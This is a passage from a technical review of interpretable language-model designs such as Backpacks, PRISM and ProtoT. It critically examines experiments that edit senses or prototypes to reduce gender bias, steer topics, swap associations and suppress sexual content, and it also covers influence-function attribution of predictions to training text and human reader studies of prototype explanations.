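A label such as "gender stereotype" or "cancer" is a guess about what a component does, and researchers can test it by editing the component. If one sense of "nurse" raises the probability that a model predicts "she", removing that sense should lower it. The probability should also fall in sentences the researchers did not use to find the sense, and other predictions should change little.

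In a Backpack or PRISM, the logits are a weighted sum of contributions from senses or prototypes, so any active one is known to have a causal effect even before it is edited. Editing it shows how large the effect is and whether it matches the label. Even a large effect in the expected direction does not show that the label is complete, because every sense and prototype scores the whole vocabulary and researchers check only a few words. It also does not explain why the Transformer gave that sense or prototype its weight. In ProtoT, nonlinear layers follow each channel, so only an experiment can show how a prototype affects a given word.

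### Turning down a gender stereotype

Hewitt and colleagues tested sense 10, which carries gender stereotypes in many profession words. They put 40 professions into 13 short prompts, such as "My CEO said that", which contain no other clue to gender. For each prompt, they divided the probability of the likelier pronoun, "he" or "she", by that of the other. They averaged these ratios, so an unbiased model would score 1.

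| Model and edit | Bias ratio | Reduction in the excess over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unmodified | 7.02 | |
| Transformer, gender direction removed | 6.72 | 5% |
| Transformer, tuned removal | 7.02 | 0% |
| Backpack, unmodified | 4.34 | |
| Backpack, sense 10 removed | 2.88 | 44% |
| Backpack, tuned removal | 2.16 | 65% |

The reported 65% is the reduction in the part of the ratio above 1:

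$$\frac{4.34 - 2.16}{4.34 - 1} \approx 0.65$$

The ratio itself fell by half to 2.16, so one pronoun is still about twice as probable as the other. A few extreme prompts can also dominate an average of ratios. For example, ratios of 1.5, 1.5 and 10 average 4.33, and cutting the last one to 3.5 lowers the average to 2.17 without changing the other two. So the result doesn't show how many professions improved.

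In tuned removal, Hewitt and colleagues removed a different fraction of sense 10 for each profession, estimating the fraction on five separate prompts. This worked better than removing the sense completely, perhaps because complete removal can overshoot. Suppose sense 10 adds 1.0 to the log-odds of "she" over "he", while the other sources of gender information together add −0.5. "She" is then 1.65 times as probable as "he". Removing the sense completely makes "he" 1.65 times as probable as "she", while removing half of it makes the two equally probable.

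For the Transformer, the researchers estimated a gender direction by subtracting the embedding of "she" from that of "he", then removed this direction from each profession's embedding. The edit had almost no effect, possibly because later layers could recover the stereotype from the rest of the embedding. This edit is closely equivalent to the Backpack edit, but it is a weak baseline because fine-tuning the Transformer or editing its later layers, which the experiment didn't test, might work much better. The Backpack was also less biased before editing, and Hewitt and colleagues have no strong hypothesis for why.

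The only reported side effect is that "they" became slightly more probable relative to "he" and "she". The paper gives no perplexity for the edited model. The edit must have changed the probabilities of other words too, because sense 10 of "nurse" also favours "professional", and sense 10 of "developer" lowers the scores of "corruption" and "HR". So even for this successful edit, "gender stereotype" does not fully describe what the sense does.

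### Steering a text towards a topic

Removing the stereotype changes one sense of each profession word, whereas steering the Backpack towards a topic changes about 320,000 senses at once. Hewitt and colleagues described each topic by a few words, such as "arts" and "culture", ranked every sense in the vocabulary by how strongly it favours those words, and multiplied the weights of the top 40%. In the strongest setting, the multiplier started at 3.3 for the top half of this group and at 3 for the rest. Each sense's multiplier falls back towards 1 as words it favours appear in the text.

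They compared reweighting senses with Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), a method for steering an ordinary Transformer. At each step, PPLM calculates what change to the network's internal activations would make the topic words more probable, and moves them slightly in that direction. This makes it considerably slower than reweighting senses. Each method generated 500 texts for each of 17 topics, and a separate classifier judged whether they were on topic. MAUVE, which measures how closely generated texts as a group resemble human ones, was used to assess quality and diversity, with a maximum score of 1.

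| Model and setting | Texts on topic | Topic words as a share of tokens | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unmodified | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.95 |
| Transformer, medium PPLM | 23.9% | 2.6% | 0.81 |
| Transformer, strong PPLM | 37.7% | 12.3% | 0.41 |
| Backpack, unmodified | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.92 |
| Backpack, medium | 24.3% | 1.5% | 0.90 |
| Backpack, strongest | 35.3% | 3.5% | 0.83 |

At a similar level of control, the Backpack's texts are better than PPLM's, and the difference grows as steering gets stronger. Under strong steering, PPLM largely repeats the topic words, which make up about one token in eight. But the Backpack has a lower MAUVE score than the unmodified Transformer in every setting, even without steering.

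Control is also limited, since almost two thirds of the Backpack's texts miss the topic at the strongest setting. Some of the texts that the classifier accepts are poor. At medium strength, the first accepted text for fashion consists mostly of the word "fashion", and the first for food begins with food trucks and turns into a report of a shooting.

Multiplying hundreds of thousands of senses will favour a topic as long as their scores point in the right direction on average, even if individual labels are wrong. The result therefore supports the scores as a whole but is weak evidence of what any one sense means.

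Ley and colleagues tried something similar with PRISM. They boosted a group of prototypes labelled as science and technology while the model continued a sentence about phishing, and the text moved on to encryption and browser security. When they suppressed the group, the text stayed on cybercrime. They print only one text for each setting and do not measure the effect, and a prompt about phishing already makes technology a likely topic.

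### Replacing a word's associations

Hewitt and colleagues also edited what the model associates with a product. They took every sense vector $c$ of "MacBook", removed the part that points towards "Apple", and added an equivalent part that points towards "HP". If $e_r$ is the row of the output matrix for "Apple" and $e_a$ the row for "HP", the new vector is

$$\tilde c = c - \frac{c \cdot e_r}{\lVert e_r\rVert^2}\,e_r + \frac{c \cdot e_r}{\lVert e_a\rVert^2}\,e_a$$

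This version follows their description. The formula they print has a different denominator, which would not remove the "Apple" part exactly.

For example, suppose the row for "Apple" is $e_r = (1, 0)$, the row for "HP" is $e_a = (0, 2)$, and the sense vector is $c = (3, 1)$. The sense scores "Apple" at 3 and "HP" at 2. The edit changes the vector to $(0, 2.5)$, which scores "Apple" at 0 and "HP" at 5, so "HP" gains the 3 points that "Apple" loses. A sense that scored "Apple" at 0 would stay the same. The exchange is exact only if the two rows are perpendicular. The rows for two computer makers probably overlap, so adding the "HP" part would bring back some of the score for "Apple".

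In one sample from the edited model, a passage about the MacBook goes on to describe HP's "Linux-based computing strategy". After another edit, which replaced the Patriots with the Colts, the model continued a sentence about the footballer Brady's role on the Colts. Hewitt and colleagues present these samples as a proof of concept. They did not measure how often the edits worked, check whether the model kept its other knowledge about MacBooks, or compare the method with another one. The MacBook edit also covers only the word "MacBook", so the model can still use the senses of "Apple" when a passage mentions Apple by name.

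*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* measures the effects of a different method, sense finetuning. The method uses canonical examples, which are simple sentences that each show a behaviour to encourage or discourage, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". For each example, it selects about ten sense vectors and trains only those. The edited model must then show the desired behaviour in more complex texts, under a strict limit on how far it may depart from the original model. In one comparison, sense finetuning improved results by 4.8%, against 0.3% for other ways of fine-tuning.

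The changes also transferred to GPT-J, the much larger Transformer whose embeddings served as a comparison in the previous section. The method leaves GPT-J unchanged and adjusts its probabilities at each token by the difference between the edited and original Backpacks' predictions. In one setting, this improved GPT-J by 4.1%, while editing GPT-J directly improved it by 1.0%. A small Backpack can therefore be used to edit a larger model's output, but it has to run alongside that model and does not show how GPT-J makes its own predictions.

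Sense finetuning finds and changes sense vectors automatically, without anyone reading their top words. Its success suggests that these vectors are a good place to make a limited change. That could be true even if nobody could name what they encode.

### Disrupting a channel in ProtoT

Yordanov and colleagues selected three prototypes in layer 9 of ProtoT by looking at the passages that write to them most strongly. Prototype 7 responds to words such as "women" and "girls", and prototype 18 to words such as "man" and "boy". Prototype 2, the control, shows no clear link to gender. The researchers disrupted each prototype in three ways: replacing its vector with random numbers, switching off its write gate, and switching off its read gate.

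All seven test sentences contain both "women" and "girls". One is the passage that activates prototype 7 most strongly, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the other six to resemble it. These are the relative changes in the probability of "women" in three of the sentences:

| Subject of the sentence | Original probability | Prototype 7, random vector | Prototype 7, write gate off | Prototype 7, read gate off | Prototype 18, write gate off | Prototype 2, write gate off |
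|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inequalities in sport | 3.21% | −17.80% | −16.60% | +7.57% | +16.95% | +2.30% |
| empowerment in science | 4.24% | −3.00% | +1.43% | −3.06% | +7.09% | +0.35% |
| protection of rights | 13.54% | +1.37% | −2.29% | +1.56% | −1.03% | −0.22% |

The 16.6% fall is relative: the probability drops from 3.21% to about 2.68%, or about half a percentage point. It occurs in the sentence about sport, which activates the prototype most. The mean change with the write gate off is −3.13%. If that mean includes all seven sentences, the other six average only about −0.9%.

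The direction of the effect is less consistent than one would expect from the label "female". Switching off the write gate made "women" more likely in the sentence about science, and raised the probability by 3.45% in a fourth sentence, which was about equal opportunities. Yordanov and colleagues write that disrupting the "male" prototype consistently made female words more likely, and they infer that the two prototypes compete. However, disrupting the "male" prototype made "women" slightly less likely in the sentence about rights.

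Switching off the two gates also gives conflicting results. Yordanov and colleagues describe switching off either gate as equivalent to removing the whole channel, so both should have the same effect. But in the sentence about sport, switching off one gate lowers the probability of "women" by 16.60%, while switching off the other raises it by 7.57%. Perhaps the remaining gate weights change differently in each case. Until someone explains the difference, the 16.60% figure is not a reliable measure of what the channel contributes.

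They repeated the experiment with other concepts, switching off the write gates of the prototypes concerned:

| Target | Mean change in probability | Largest fall in probability | Mean change in perplexity | Highest change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | −9.96% | 21.54% | +1.62% | +3.47% |
| COVID | −4.52% | 21.97% | +0.76% | +5.58% |
| women | −3.13% | 16.60% | −0.08% | +0.29% |
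| girls | −2.36% | 10.67% | −0.18% | +0.29% |
| mental | −0.73% | 2.20% | −1.20% | −0.04% |

The edit for New Zealand has the largest average effect, and the one for "mental" has almost none. The figures are biased towards showing success. When Yordanov and colleagues tested several prototypes or training runs for a concept, they used the most negative change for each sentence. They excluded cases in which the target word originally had a probability below 1%.

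The paper calls the edits "highly surgical" because perplexity usually changed by less than 1%. But perplexity was measured only on the test sentences, so it would not have shown damage to predictions about unrelated subjects. Perplexity also averages over every token in a sentence and can stay nearly constant when an edit has little effect, as with "mental".

### Reweighting prototypes to answer questions

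Ley and colleagues tested whether changing the influence of PRISM's prototypes could improve its answers to multiple-choice questions. They froze their largest model, which had been trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, and fitted a small linear controller for each test using that test's own training questions. The controller adds a correction to the model's score for each possible answer, based on the active prototypes. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of controller to the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same model's final hidden states.

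| Test | PRISM | With prototype controller | With autoencoder controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41.86 | 43.24 | 43.37 |
| OpenBookQA | 35.20 | 37.20 | 34.20 |
| ARC Challenge | 30.38 | 31.50 | 29.44 |
| ARC Easy | 54.88 | 61.27 | 56.58 |
| Mean | 40.58 | 43.30 | 40.90 |

The prototype controller adds 2.72 points on average, and the autoencoder controller adds 0.32. More than half of the prototype controller's total gain comes from ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and its average gain on the other three tests is 1.50 points. The autoencoder controller does slightly better than the prototype controller on HellaSwag. The autoencoder was trained on only 10 million tokens, a thousandth of what PRISM and its prototypes had processed, so more training might narrow the gap.

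The 2.72-point average leaves out tests with two possible answers, on which neither controller brought consistent gains. Ley and colleagues suggest those tests are more sensitive to a model's general preference for one answer.

A controller on the full hidden state would have been a useful comparison, because it would show how much of the gain comes just from learning on the training questions. The ordinary baseline model had no such training, so comparing its average of 40.35 with the 43.30 is not fair.

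The corrections are easy to inspect. One OpenBookQA question asks what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb. PRISM's original answer was "white light". The controller suppressed a prototype for colour and light and boosted two for electricity and heat, which changed the answer to "heat". Ley and colleagues print three such corrections, all successful. They print none that made an answer wrong, though those would show just as much about what the controller learned.

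Ley and colleagues let the controller work from each prototype's contribution to the answer, its activation, or both, and used validation questions to choose the best version for each test. The controller therefore does not always reweight the prototypes' contributions to the logits. A controller based on activations can raise an answer's score whenever a prototype is active, even if the prototype's own contribution lowers it. The activation then serves as a clue to the right answer, so a gain does not confirm that the prototype's top words describe its role.

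### Suppressing sexual content

In the largest editing experiment, Ley and colleagues tried to remove a whole category of content, sexual text, from PRISM's output. They compared the top words of the model's 16,384 prototypes with a list of sexual keywords and found 86 matching prototypes. At each step of generation, they subtracted five times these prototypes' contributions. They generated 50,000 pairs of texts from the same prompts, with one text in each pair edited and the other not. A language-model judge scored every text for sexual content and writing quality, each from 0 to 2.

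The average score for sexual content fell 77%, from 0.668 to 0.154, while average quality stayed at about 1.0. A stronger edit, which subtracted the contributions 20 times, almost eliminated the sexual content but badly damaged the writing.

Only 555 of the unedited texts scored 2, the score the judge gave to texts that develop a concrete sexual situation. Another 32,275 scored 1, which covers mild innuendo but also clinical, survey and policy discussions of sexuality. Those scoring 1 account for 97% of the original average, so most of the measured improvement comes from moving the model away from restrained writing about sex, which a health service or a school might want to keep.

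For the 555 worst texts, Ley and colleagues report a fall from 2.0 to 0.144. This exaggerates the effect of the edit, because they selected these cases for their high scores. A text can score 2 partly by chance, and a second unedited text from the same prompt would often score lower. The edited scores suggest that chance plays a large part:

| Score of the unedited text | Number of pairs | Average score of the edited text |
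|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,170 | about 0.12 |
| 1 | 32,275 | about 0.17 |
| 2 | 555 | 0.144 |

The edited texts score about the same whatever the unedited text scored. If chance alone decided which unedited texts scored 2, a second unedited text for the same prompts would average 0.668. Selection would then explain 1.33 of the 1.86 points by which these worst cases improved, or 72%. If the prompt fully determined the score, selection would explain none of the improvement. Generating a second unedited text for each prompt would show how much selection explains, but Ley and colleagues report no such test. Selection does not affect the fall from 0.668 to 0.154, because that average covers all the pairs. Chance can also raise scores, and 2,060 pairs that started at 0 scored higher after the edit.

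Ley and colleagues stress that they suppress prototypes and do not ban words. However, they subtract each suppressed prototype's contribution five times, which reverses its effect. If a prototype adds 1.2 to the logit of "sexual", subtracting that once brings its contribution to zero, and subtracting it five times brings it to −4.8. The edit also applies to prototypes outside the 32 active ones if they have some similarity to the hidden state. In effect, it penalises the words these prototypes favour, and the penalty grows as the context becomes more similar to the prototypes.

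A token penalty would subtract a fixed amount from the logits of the same keywords in every context. It needs no prototypes and works with any language model. Ley and colleagues do not compare their edit with such a penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that prototypes make suppression more effective or more precise. The prototype edit might work better for words that are harmless in most contexts, but confirming this would require a direct comparison.

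The precision of this edit is doubtful. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that the keyword search also selected prototypes for general language about gender. One of the 86 suppressed prototypes favours "woman", "girl", "female", "transgender" and "lesbian", so suppressing it also makes the model less likely to use these words in harmless texts. The prompts were designed to produce sexual content, so the quality scores do not measure the effect on ordinary writing about women, medicine or relationships.

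The quality score also misses some damage on the prompts it does cover. One edited text begins with "The pornographic material showed", switches to Japanese characters and then starts a new document about economic crises. It received a quality score of 1, the same as the unedited text.

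## Tracing predictions to training text

PRISM presents each prototype with the training passages nearest to it. A passage that resembles the current input did not necessarily cause the model's prediction, though readers may easily assume it did. Ley and Adebayo encourage this assumption by offering PRISM as a way to find out which training samples a model relies on. They suggest, for example, that a medical answer might draw 60% from a prototype grounded in peer-reviewed abstracts.

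### Resemblance and cause

Ley and Adebayo scan the training data once and store, for each prototype, the training positions whose hidden states are nearest to it. For a new prediction, their method divides each active prototype's activation among its stored positions, usually equally. If a prototype with an activation of 0.6 has three stored positions, each gets 0.2. This takes no more computation than generating the token.

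The hidden states in this comparison come from the finished model, so their similarity does not show how a passage affected the model during training. If the model processed a news story written after its training ended, the story might lie closer to a prototype than any training passage does and head the list without having influenced the model. Ley and Adebayo also report that the best similarities level off after about 1% of the training data has been scanned. The rest probably contains many passages that match about as well, so removing the few displayed passages from the training data might change almost nothing. Even in a classifier that replaces its prototypes with training texts, a similar text would probably take the place of a deleted one.

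A training passage caused a prediction if the model would have predicted something different without it. The direct test is to remove the passage, retrain the model and compare the predictions, which takes one training run per passage.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training documents most similar to a query are the ones that taught the model the answer. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the outputs of made-up functions, so the model could only have learned each fact from the documents about it. They ranked documents by how similar their final hidden states were to the query's, which worked poorly in every setting. A keyword search did much better because the documents contained the functions' distinctive names. PRISM's hidden states might work better, since this model was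 an ordinary Transformer without clustering losses and the comparison used only the last position of each text. But PRISM also finds its nearest passages by similarity between final hidden states.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a passage without retraining. They use the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the score of training passage $s$ for query $q$ as

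$$I(s, q) = \nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(s)$$

$L(s)$ and $L(q)$ are the model's losses on the passage $s$ and the query $q$. $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the parameters, which describes the loss's curvature. Dividing the score by the number of training passages estimates how much the query's loss would rise if $s$ were removed, so a positive score means that the passage helped.

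The Hessian matters because the rest of the training data constrains some parameters more than others. Suppose a model has two parameters and a diagonal Hessian with entries 1 and 10. The query's gradient is $(1, 1)$, and two passages have gradients $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 6)$. The dot products of the query's gradient with the passages' gradients give scores of 2 and 6. With the inverse Hessian, the scores are 2 and 0.6, so the first passage ranks higher, because the second passage's larger gradient is on a parameter that the other data constrains ten times as strongly.

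A full Hessian also has off-diagonal entries, which describe how changing one parameter changes the loss gradient with respect to another. For a model with 124 million parameters, the matrix has about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take about 60 petabytes, even before inverting the matrix.

The standard approximation, EK-FAC, makes the problem manageable. It treats each layer separately, ignoring how layers interact. It builds each layer's Hessian from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs then needs about 1.2 million numbers instead of 350 billion, and inverting the two small matrices is enough to invert the layer's Hessian. Finally, it keeps the directions given by the small matrices but re-estimates the curvature along each one from data, as *From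 Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) explains. Sindlinger and colleagues omitted this last correction because it did not clearly improve their results.

Even with an exact inverse, the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Training usually stops earlier, where the loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The usual fixes change what the score measures. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a neural network's influence scores describe how the trained model would respond if a passage were given more weight. They do not directly predict the result of retraining without it.

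### How PRISM simplifies the Hessian

Ley and colleagues restrict the calculation to the prototype vectors and leave the Transformer's parameters out. They then hold the active prototypes fixed and work out the Hessian of two parts of the training objective, the reconstruction loss and the clustering losses. With $K$ prototypes of $d$ numbers each, it is

$$H = \eta\, G \otimes I_d + \mathrm{diag}(B_1, \dots, B_K), \qquad G = \sum_t a_t a_t^\top$$

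The vector $a_t$ contains the prototype activations at training position $t$, and $\eta$ is a constant. $G$ records shared usage, and the symbol $\otimes I_d$ means that the same table applies to each of the $d$ coordinates. Suppose a bank has two prototypes, with activations of $(0.8, 0.6)$ at one position, $(0.9, 0)$ at a second and $(0, 0.7)$ at a third. Then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1.45 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.85 \end{pmatrix}$$

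The 0.48 comes entirely from the first position, because both prototypes are active only there. If they were never active at the same position, the entry would be zero and one could treat each prototype separately.

The clustering losses add a block $B_i$ for each prototype and no connections between prototypes. They compare directions, so they resist turning a prototype but not lengthening it. Ley and colleagues simplify each block to a single stiffness, $D_i = A_i / \lVert p_i\rVert^2$, where $A_i$ is the weighted sum of the activations that the clustering losses select for prototype $i$. This treats turning and lengthening alike. They then divide shared usage by stiffness:

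$$M_{ij} = \frac{\eta\, G_{ij}}{\sqrt{D_i D_j}}, \qquad \kappa(I + M) \le 1 + \lambda_{\max}(M)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}(M)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $M$, and $\kappa$ is the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. A high condition number magnifies errors. When $\kappa$ is 1,000, a 0.1% error in the Hessian can produce an error as large as the answer itself. Stronger clustering raises the stiffness, which makes $M$ smaller and lowers the upper bound on $\kappa(I + M)$. Dividing by each prototype's own stiffness then becomes a reasonable substitute for inverting the whole matrix.

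Ley and colleagues measured these quantities in TinyStories models with 4,096 prototypes. The condition number of $M$ fell from $6.18 \times 10^7$ without clustering to $4.56 \times 10^2$ with the strongest clustering. The proportion of shared usage belonging to the most connected 5% of prototypes also fell, from 94.6% to 65.1%, but this small group still links many other prototypes.

The fall in the condition number is less conclusive than it looks, because the theorem concerns $I + M$ and the figures describe $M$ alone. If $M$ had eigenvalues of 0.1 and 0.000001, its condition number would be 100,000, but that of $I + M$ would be about 1.1. The largest eigenvalue of $M$ is the relevant quantity, and Ley and colleagues found that it fell too. Some of that fall is automatic, since doubling the weights of both clustering losses halves $M$ even if the prototypes don't move. Without clustering,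 the formula for $D_i$ gives zero, so the value for that case must depend on some extra convention.

### Storing the training text as short records

The calculation is fast because each training position involves only a few prototypes. For each position, Ley and colleagues store the active prototypes, their activations, the next token and a summary of the probabilities that the prototypes alone would give. For a query, they calculate one direction in prototype space, adjust it for curvature and multiply it by the stored records.

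Without the curvature adjustment and the clustering terms, the score is

$$S(s, q) = \Big(\sum_i a_{s,i}\, a_{q,i}\Big)\,(e_s \cdot e_q)$$

The first factor is large if the training position $s$ and the query $q$ activate the same prototypes. The second compares prediction errors, where each error $e$ is the average of the output matrix's rows, weighted by the predicted probabilities, minus the row of the token that followed.

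This is more informative than a list of nearest passages. If "help" and "bit" were the only likely next words in the TinyStories sentence about Timmy, with equal probabilities, a training passage that activates the same prototypes would get a positive score as evidence for "help" if it continues with "help", and a negative score if it continues with "bit". The passage with the negative score may have a hidden state that is just as similar.

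### When the fixed conditions fail

The theorem applies to changes in the prototypes so small that the active sets, the activations in the reconstruction and the closest matches in the clustering losses stay the same. Suppose a model activates only one prototype at a time, and two prototypes have similarities of 0.801 and 0.799 to a hidden state. Rotating one slightly can reverse their order. The reconstruction then jumps from one vector to the other, and no second derivative can predict that jump. The reversal also makes the shared-usage table and the stored records outdated. Removing a large group of passages is more likely to cause such changes than removing one sentence.

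Retraining would also change the Transformer, and this is a serious limitation. Ley and colleagues hold the residual fixed when they move PRISM's prototypes. If the residual could adjust, as it would in a retrained model, moving the prototypes alone would change no prediction. A passage could then affect the prediction only through the Transformer and the output matrix. The prototype score can still be useful if passages that use the same prototypes tend to have similar effects on those parameters, but the theorem does not establish this.

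The score also combines different losses. The Hessian and the training passage's gradient both include clustering, but the Hessian's other loss is reconstruction and the gradient's is next-word prediction. If training follows the published formula, next-word prediction never moves the prototypes directly, so this gradient differs from the one that the passage contributed to their updates during training. Ley and colleagues call the result an "influence-style quantity", which is more accurate than calling it the effect of removing the passage.

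### The test on children's stories

Ley and colleagues tested the method on a TinyStories model with 124 million parameters. They used five query contexts, scored four to eight target tokens in each, and combined the token scores to rank whole training sequences.

The low-compute score, which uses stored records and one stiffness value per prototype, kept about 80% of the top 5% of sequences in PRISM's full ranking, while a random choice would keep 5%. It also did better than a score that used full prototype gradients but ignored curvature, which is evidence that the theory is useful in practice.

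Ley and colleagues measured agreement with EK-FAC separately from the 80% figure. They found substantial overlap, which increased when they took curvature into account. EK-FAC covers far more of the model than the prototype bank does, so the overlap is evidence that the prototypes capture part of a wider pattern of influence. Five contexts from simple stories are too few to show how well this holds for other kinds of text.

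The faster score took 1/470 as long per query as EK-FAC on the same graphics processor. Without stored records, PRISM was only twice as fast as EK-FAC, so nearly all the gain comes from preparing the training text in advance. The time per query excludes that preparation, which is worthwhile when someone asks many questions about the same model. The records can still take up a lot of storage. For 10 billion training tokens with 32 active prototypes each, storing every prototype number and activation at two bytes apiece takes 1.28 terabytes, before the other contents of the records.

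### Why agreement with EK-FAC is not enough

Ley and colleagues use EK-FAC as a strong reference but say it is not ground truth. Two rankings can overlap because both include the real causes or because both contain the same errors. Where they disagree, the amount of overlap does not show which is right.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions against controlled retraining. They removed every sentence they could find with a particular grammatical construction, trained a second model on the rest, and kept the test questions that only the first model answered correctly. They checked what share of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the construction. With their largest models, the best methods reached 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars" but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The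 boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

Facts were harder to trace. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences found by K-FAC, the version without the last correction, mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. Another 19% mentioned both. These models were small, and each result came from a single training run.

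EK-FAC was also less accurate in Yu and colleagues' tests when many documents stated the same fact. It recovered 70% of the sources when each fact had one document, but only 45% when each had 50. One cause was the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is nearly zero for tokens the model already predicts confidently, so the token that states a well-learned fact may contribute little to the score. PRISM's score uses a similar gradient and could have the same weakness.

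Yu and colleagues changed the loss and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. On a separate collection of factual texts, they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained. Accuracy fell by 46%, compared with 30% when they used the standard EK-FAC ranking. Standard EK-FAC had therefore ranked some influential documents too low, and so would any method that copied its ranking perfectly.

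Ley and colleagues leave retraining studies of PRISM to future work. They argue that explaining one trained model is a legitimate aim and that retraining is not the only standard. This is reasonable for questions about which prototypes a prediction uses, but someone who asks whether a copyrighted book changed the model's output wants to know what the output would have been if the book had been left out of the training data. No independent retraining test of PRISM's attributions appears to have been published.

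The TinyStories model is small enough for such a test. Researchers could remove the sequences that PRISM ranks highest, retrain the model several times, and measure how much less probable the original predictions become. They could then compare this with the effect of removing the same number of random sequences, nearest passages, or EK-FAC's top choices. If removing the nearest passages had as large an effect, the curvature calculation would add nothing beyond simple resemblance.

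## Tests with readers and with altered inputs

Edits and retraining can show whether a prototype matters to the model, but not whether a person who sees it learns anything. Researchers can ask readers whether they like an explanation, whether it helps them predict the model's answer, and whether it helps them do the task better. The answers can differ, since a reader may find an explanation clear but make a mistake by relying on it.

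All the available reader studies tested prototype classifiers. There appears to be no published reader study of Backpacks or PRISM. Yordanov and colleagues mention a human evaluation of ProtoT's prototypes when discussing the prototypes' themes, but they do not say there who took part or what the task was.

### Picking the most similar prototype

Ming and colleagues tested ProSeNet with non-experts in machine learning recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each question showed a short restaurant review with the model's closest-matching prototype and two random ones. Participants chose the prototype with the most similar sentiment or answered "None of the above". The study had 70 questions, with about 12.5 valid responses each. The most popular option for each question counted as correct.

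The model's match was the correct option for 61.8% of the questions, while choosing at random among the three prototypes would be right a third of the time. Individual participants chose the correct option 66.7% of the time. Ming and colleagues then used the disagreements to improve the model, replacing 13 of its 80 prototypes and deleting 5. In a second round, the model scored 68.2% and the participants 69.8%.

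The researchers call the model's improvement significant, but 6.4 percentage points is only about four questions. The scores leave out questions where "None of the above" won the vote. If these are the 13.1% reported as "None of the above", counting them as failures would lower the model's first score to about 54%. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers discarded responses from people who agreed with the majority less than half the time.

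Hong and colleagues used the same kind of question to compare ProtoryNet with ProSeNet. They surveyed 42 non-technical users from Mechanical Turk and 69 people from their own institution who held at least a master's degree and had advanced knowledge of recurrent networks. The survey had ten questions for each model, and both groups agreed with ProtoryNet's matches significantly more often than with ProSeNet's. Both groups also rated choosing a prototype as easier with ProtoryNet, and the difference in ratings was larger among the technical users. Of all the measures in the four studies, this rating comes closest to showing whether people like the explanations.

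ProtoryNet compares single sentences, while ProSeNet compares whole reviews, so the survey questions for ProtoryNet were probably easier to read. The random options may also have been easier to reject. After pruning, ProtoryNet needs only 15 prototypes for restaurant reviews, including "I love this place" and "Food was terrible". If the survey used the pruned model, many of the wrong options would have had the opposite sentiment. Sentence prototypes may still be better for readers, but the survey does not show that ProtoryNet measures similarity in a more human way than ProSeNet.

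In another part of the survey, participants learned how one of the two models works, then saw three wrong predictions and had to find the badly matched prototype behind each. Technical users did better with ProtoryNet, but the difference for non-technical users was not significant. Participants knew that every prediction was wrong, so the test did not measure whether they could notice a mistake, which is often the hard part in ordinary use.

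### Predicting the model's answer

Das and colleagues tested whether ProtoTEx's explanations help people predict its decisions about propaganda. They used 20 sentences, half of which the model had misclassified, and told their Mechanical Turk participants to expect this error rate. For each sentence, participants saw five training examples and guessed whether the model had classified it as propaganda. The examples represented the five prototypes that most influenced the decision, except in the control condition, where the researchers chose them at random.

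Participants were correct 50% of the time with ProtoTEx's examples and 43.3% with random ones. The published percentages fit 60 responses per condition, which gives these counts:

| Examples shown | Correct | Wrong | No prediction | Correct among predictions made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From ProtoTEx | 30 | 25 | 5 | 55% |
| Random | 26 | 20 | 14 | 57% |

The improvement came entirely from participants' willingness to guess. When they made a prediction, they were no more accurate with ProtoTEx's examples than with random ones. So the explanations seem to have made people more confident without much improving their understanding of the model.

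Xie and colleagues report far better results for proto-lm. They took 50 examples from each of two datasets and asked three Mechanical Turk workers about each example. SST-2 contains film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and QNLI contains pairs of a question and a sentence that may or may not answer it. The workers saw the five most similar prototypes, random prototypes, or highlights from one of three post-hoc tools that mark influential words. These are the percentages of model decisions they reproduced:

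| Explanation | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Random prototypes | 42.3 | 48.7 |
| Guided Backprop | 78.0 | 88.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 84.7 | 84.3 |
| LIME | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| proto-lm's prototypes | 90.0 | 92.0 |

The lead over LIME is small, about four of 150 responses on SST-2 and fewer on QNLI. The comparison was also uneven. In the sample questionnaires, workers who saw prototypes had to state the model's decision, while those who saw highlights had to choose the review's main sentiment.

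The prototype questionnaire also printed the correct label under each matched review. In the published sample, all five labels are "positive", so a worker could give the right answer without reading any reviews. Since proto-lm's training pulls texts towards prototypes of their own class, the labels of the nearest prototypes will often reveal the prediction. A control group that saw only the five labels would show whether adding the prototype texts improves workers' answers.

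Workers could also do well by ignoring the model and judging the reviews themselves. The best proto-lm models are about 97% accurate on SST-2 and 95% on QNLI, so the correct answer is nearly always the model's answer. The ProtoTEx study's test is harder because the model is wrong on half the sample, so participants can do well only by working out how its judgments differ from their own.

### Doing the task better

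Das and colleagues also asked participants to identify propaganda in the same 20 sentences themselves. Without help, they were right 59% of the time. Showing five random training examples reduced this to 44%, so random examples are a poor baseline for judging whether an explanation helps. An explanation could beat that baseline by 10 points and still leave people less accurate than with no explanation.

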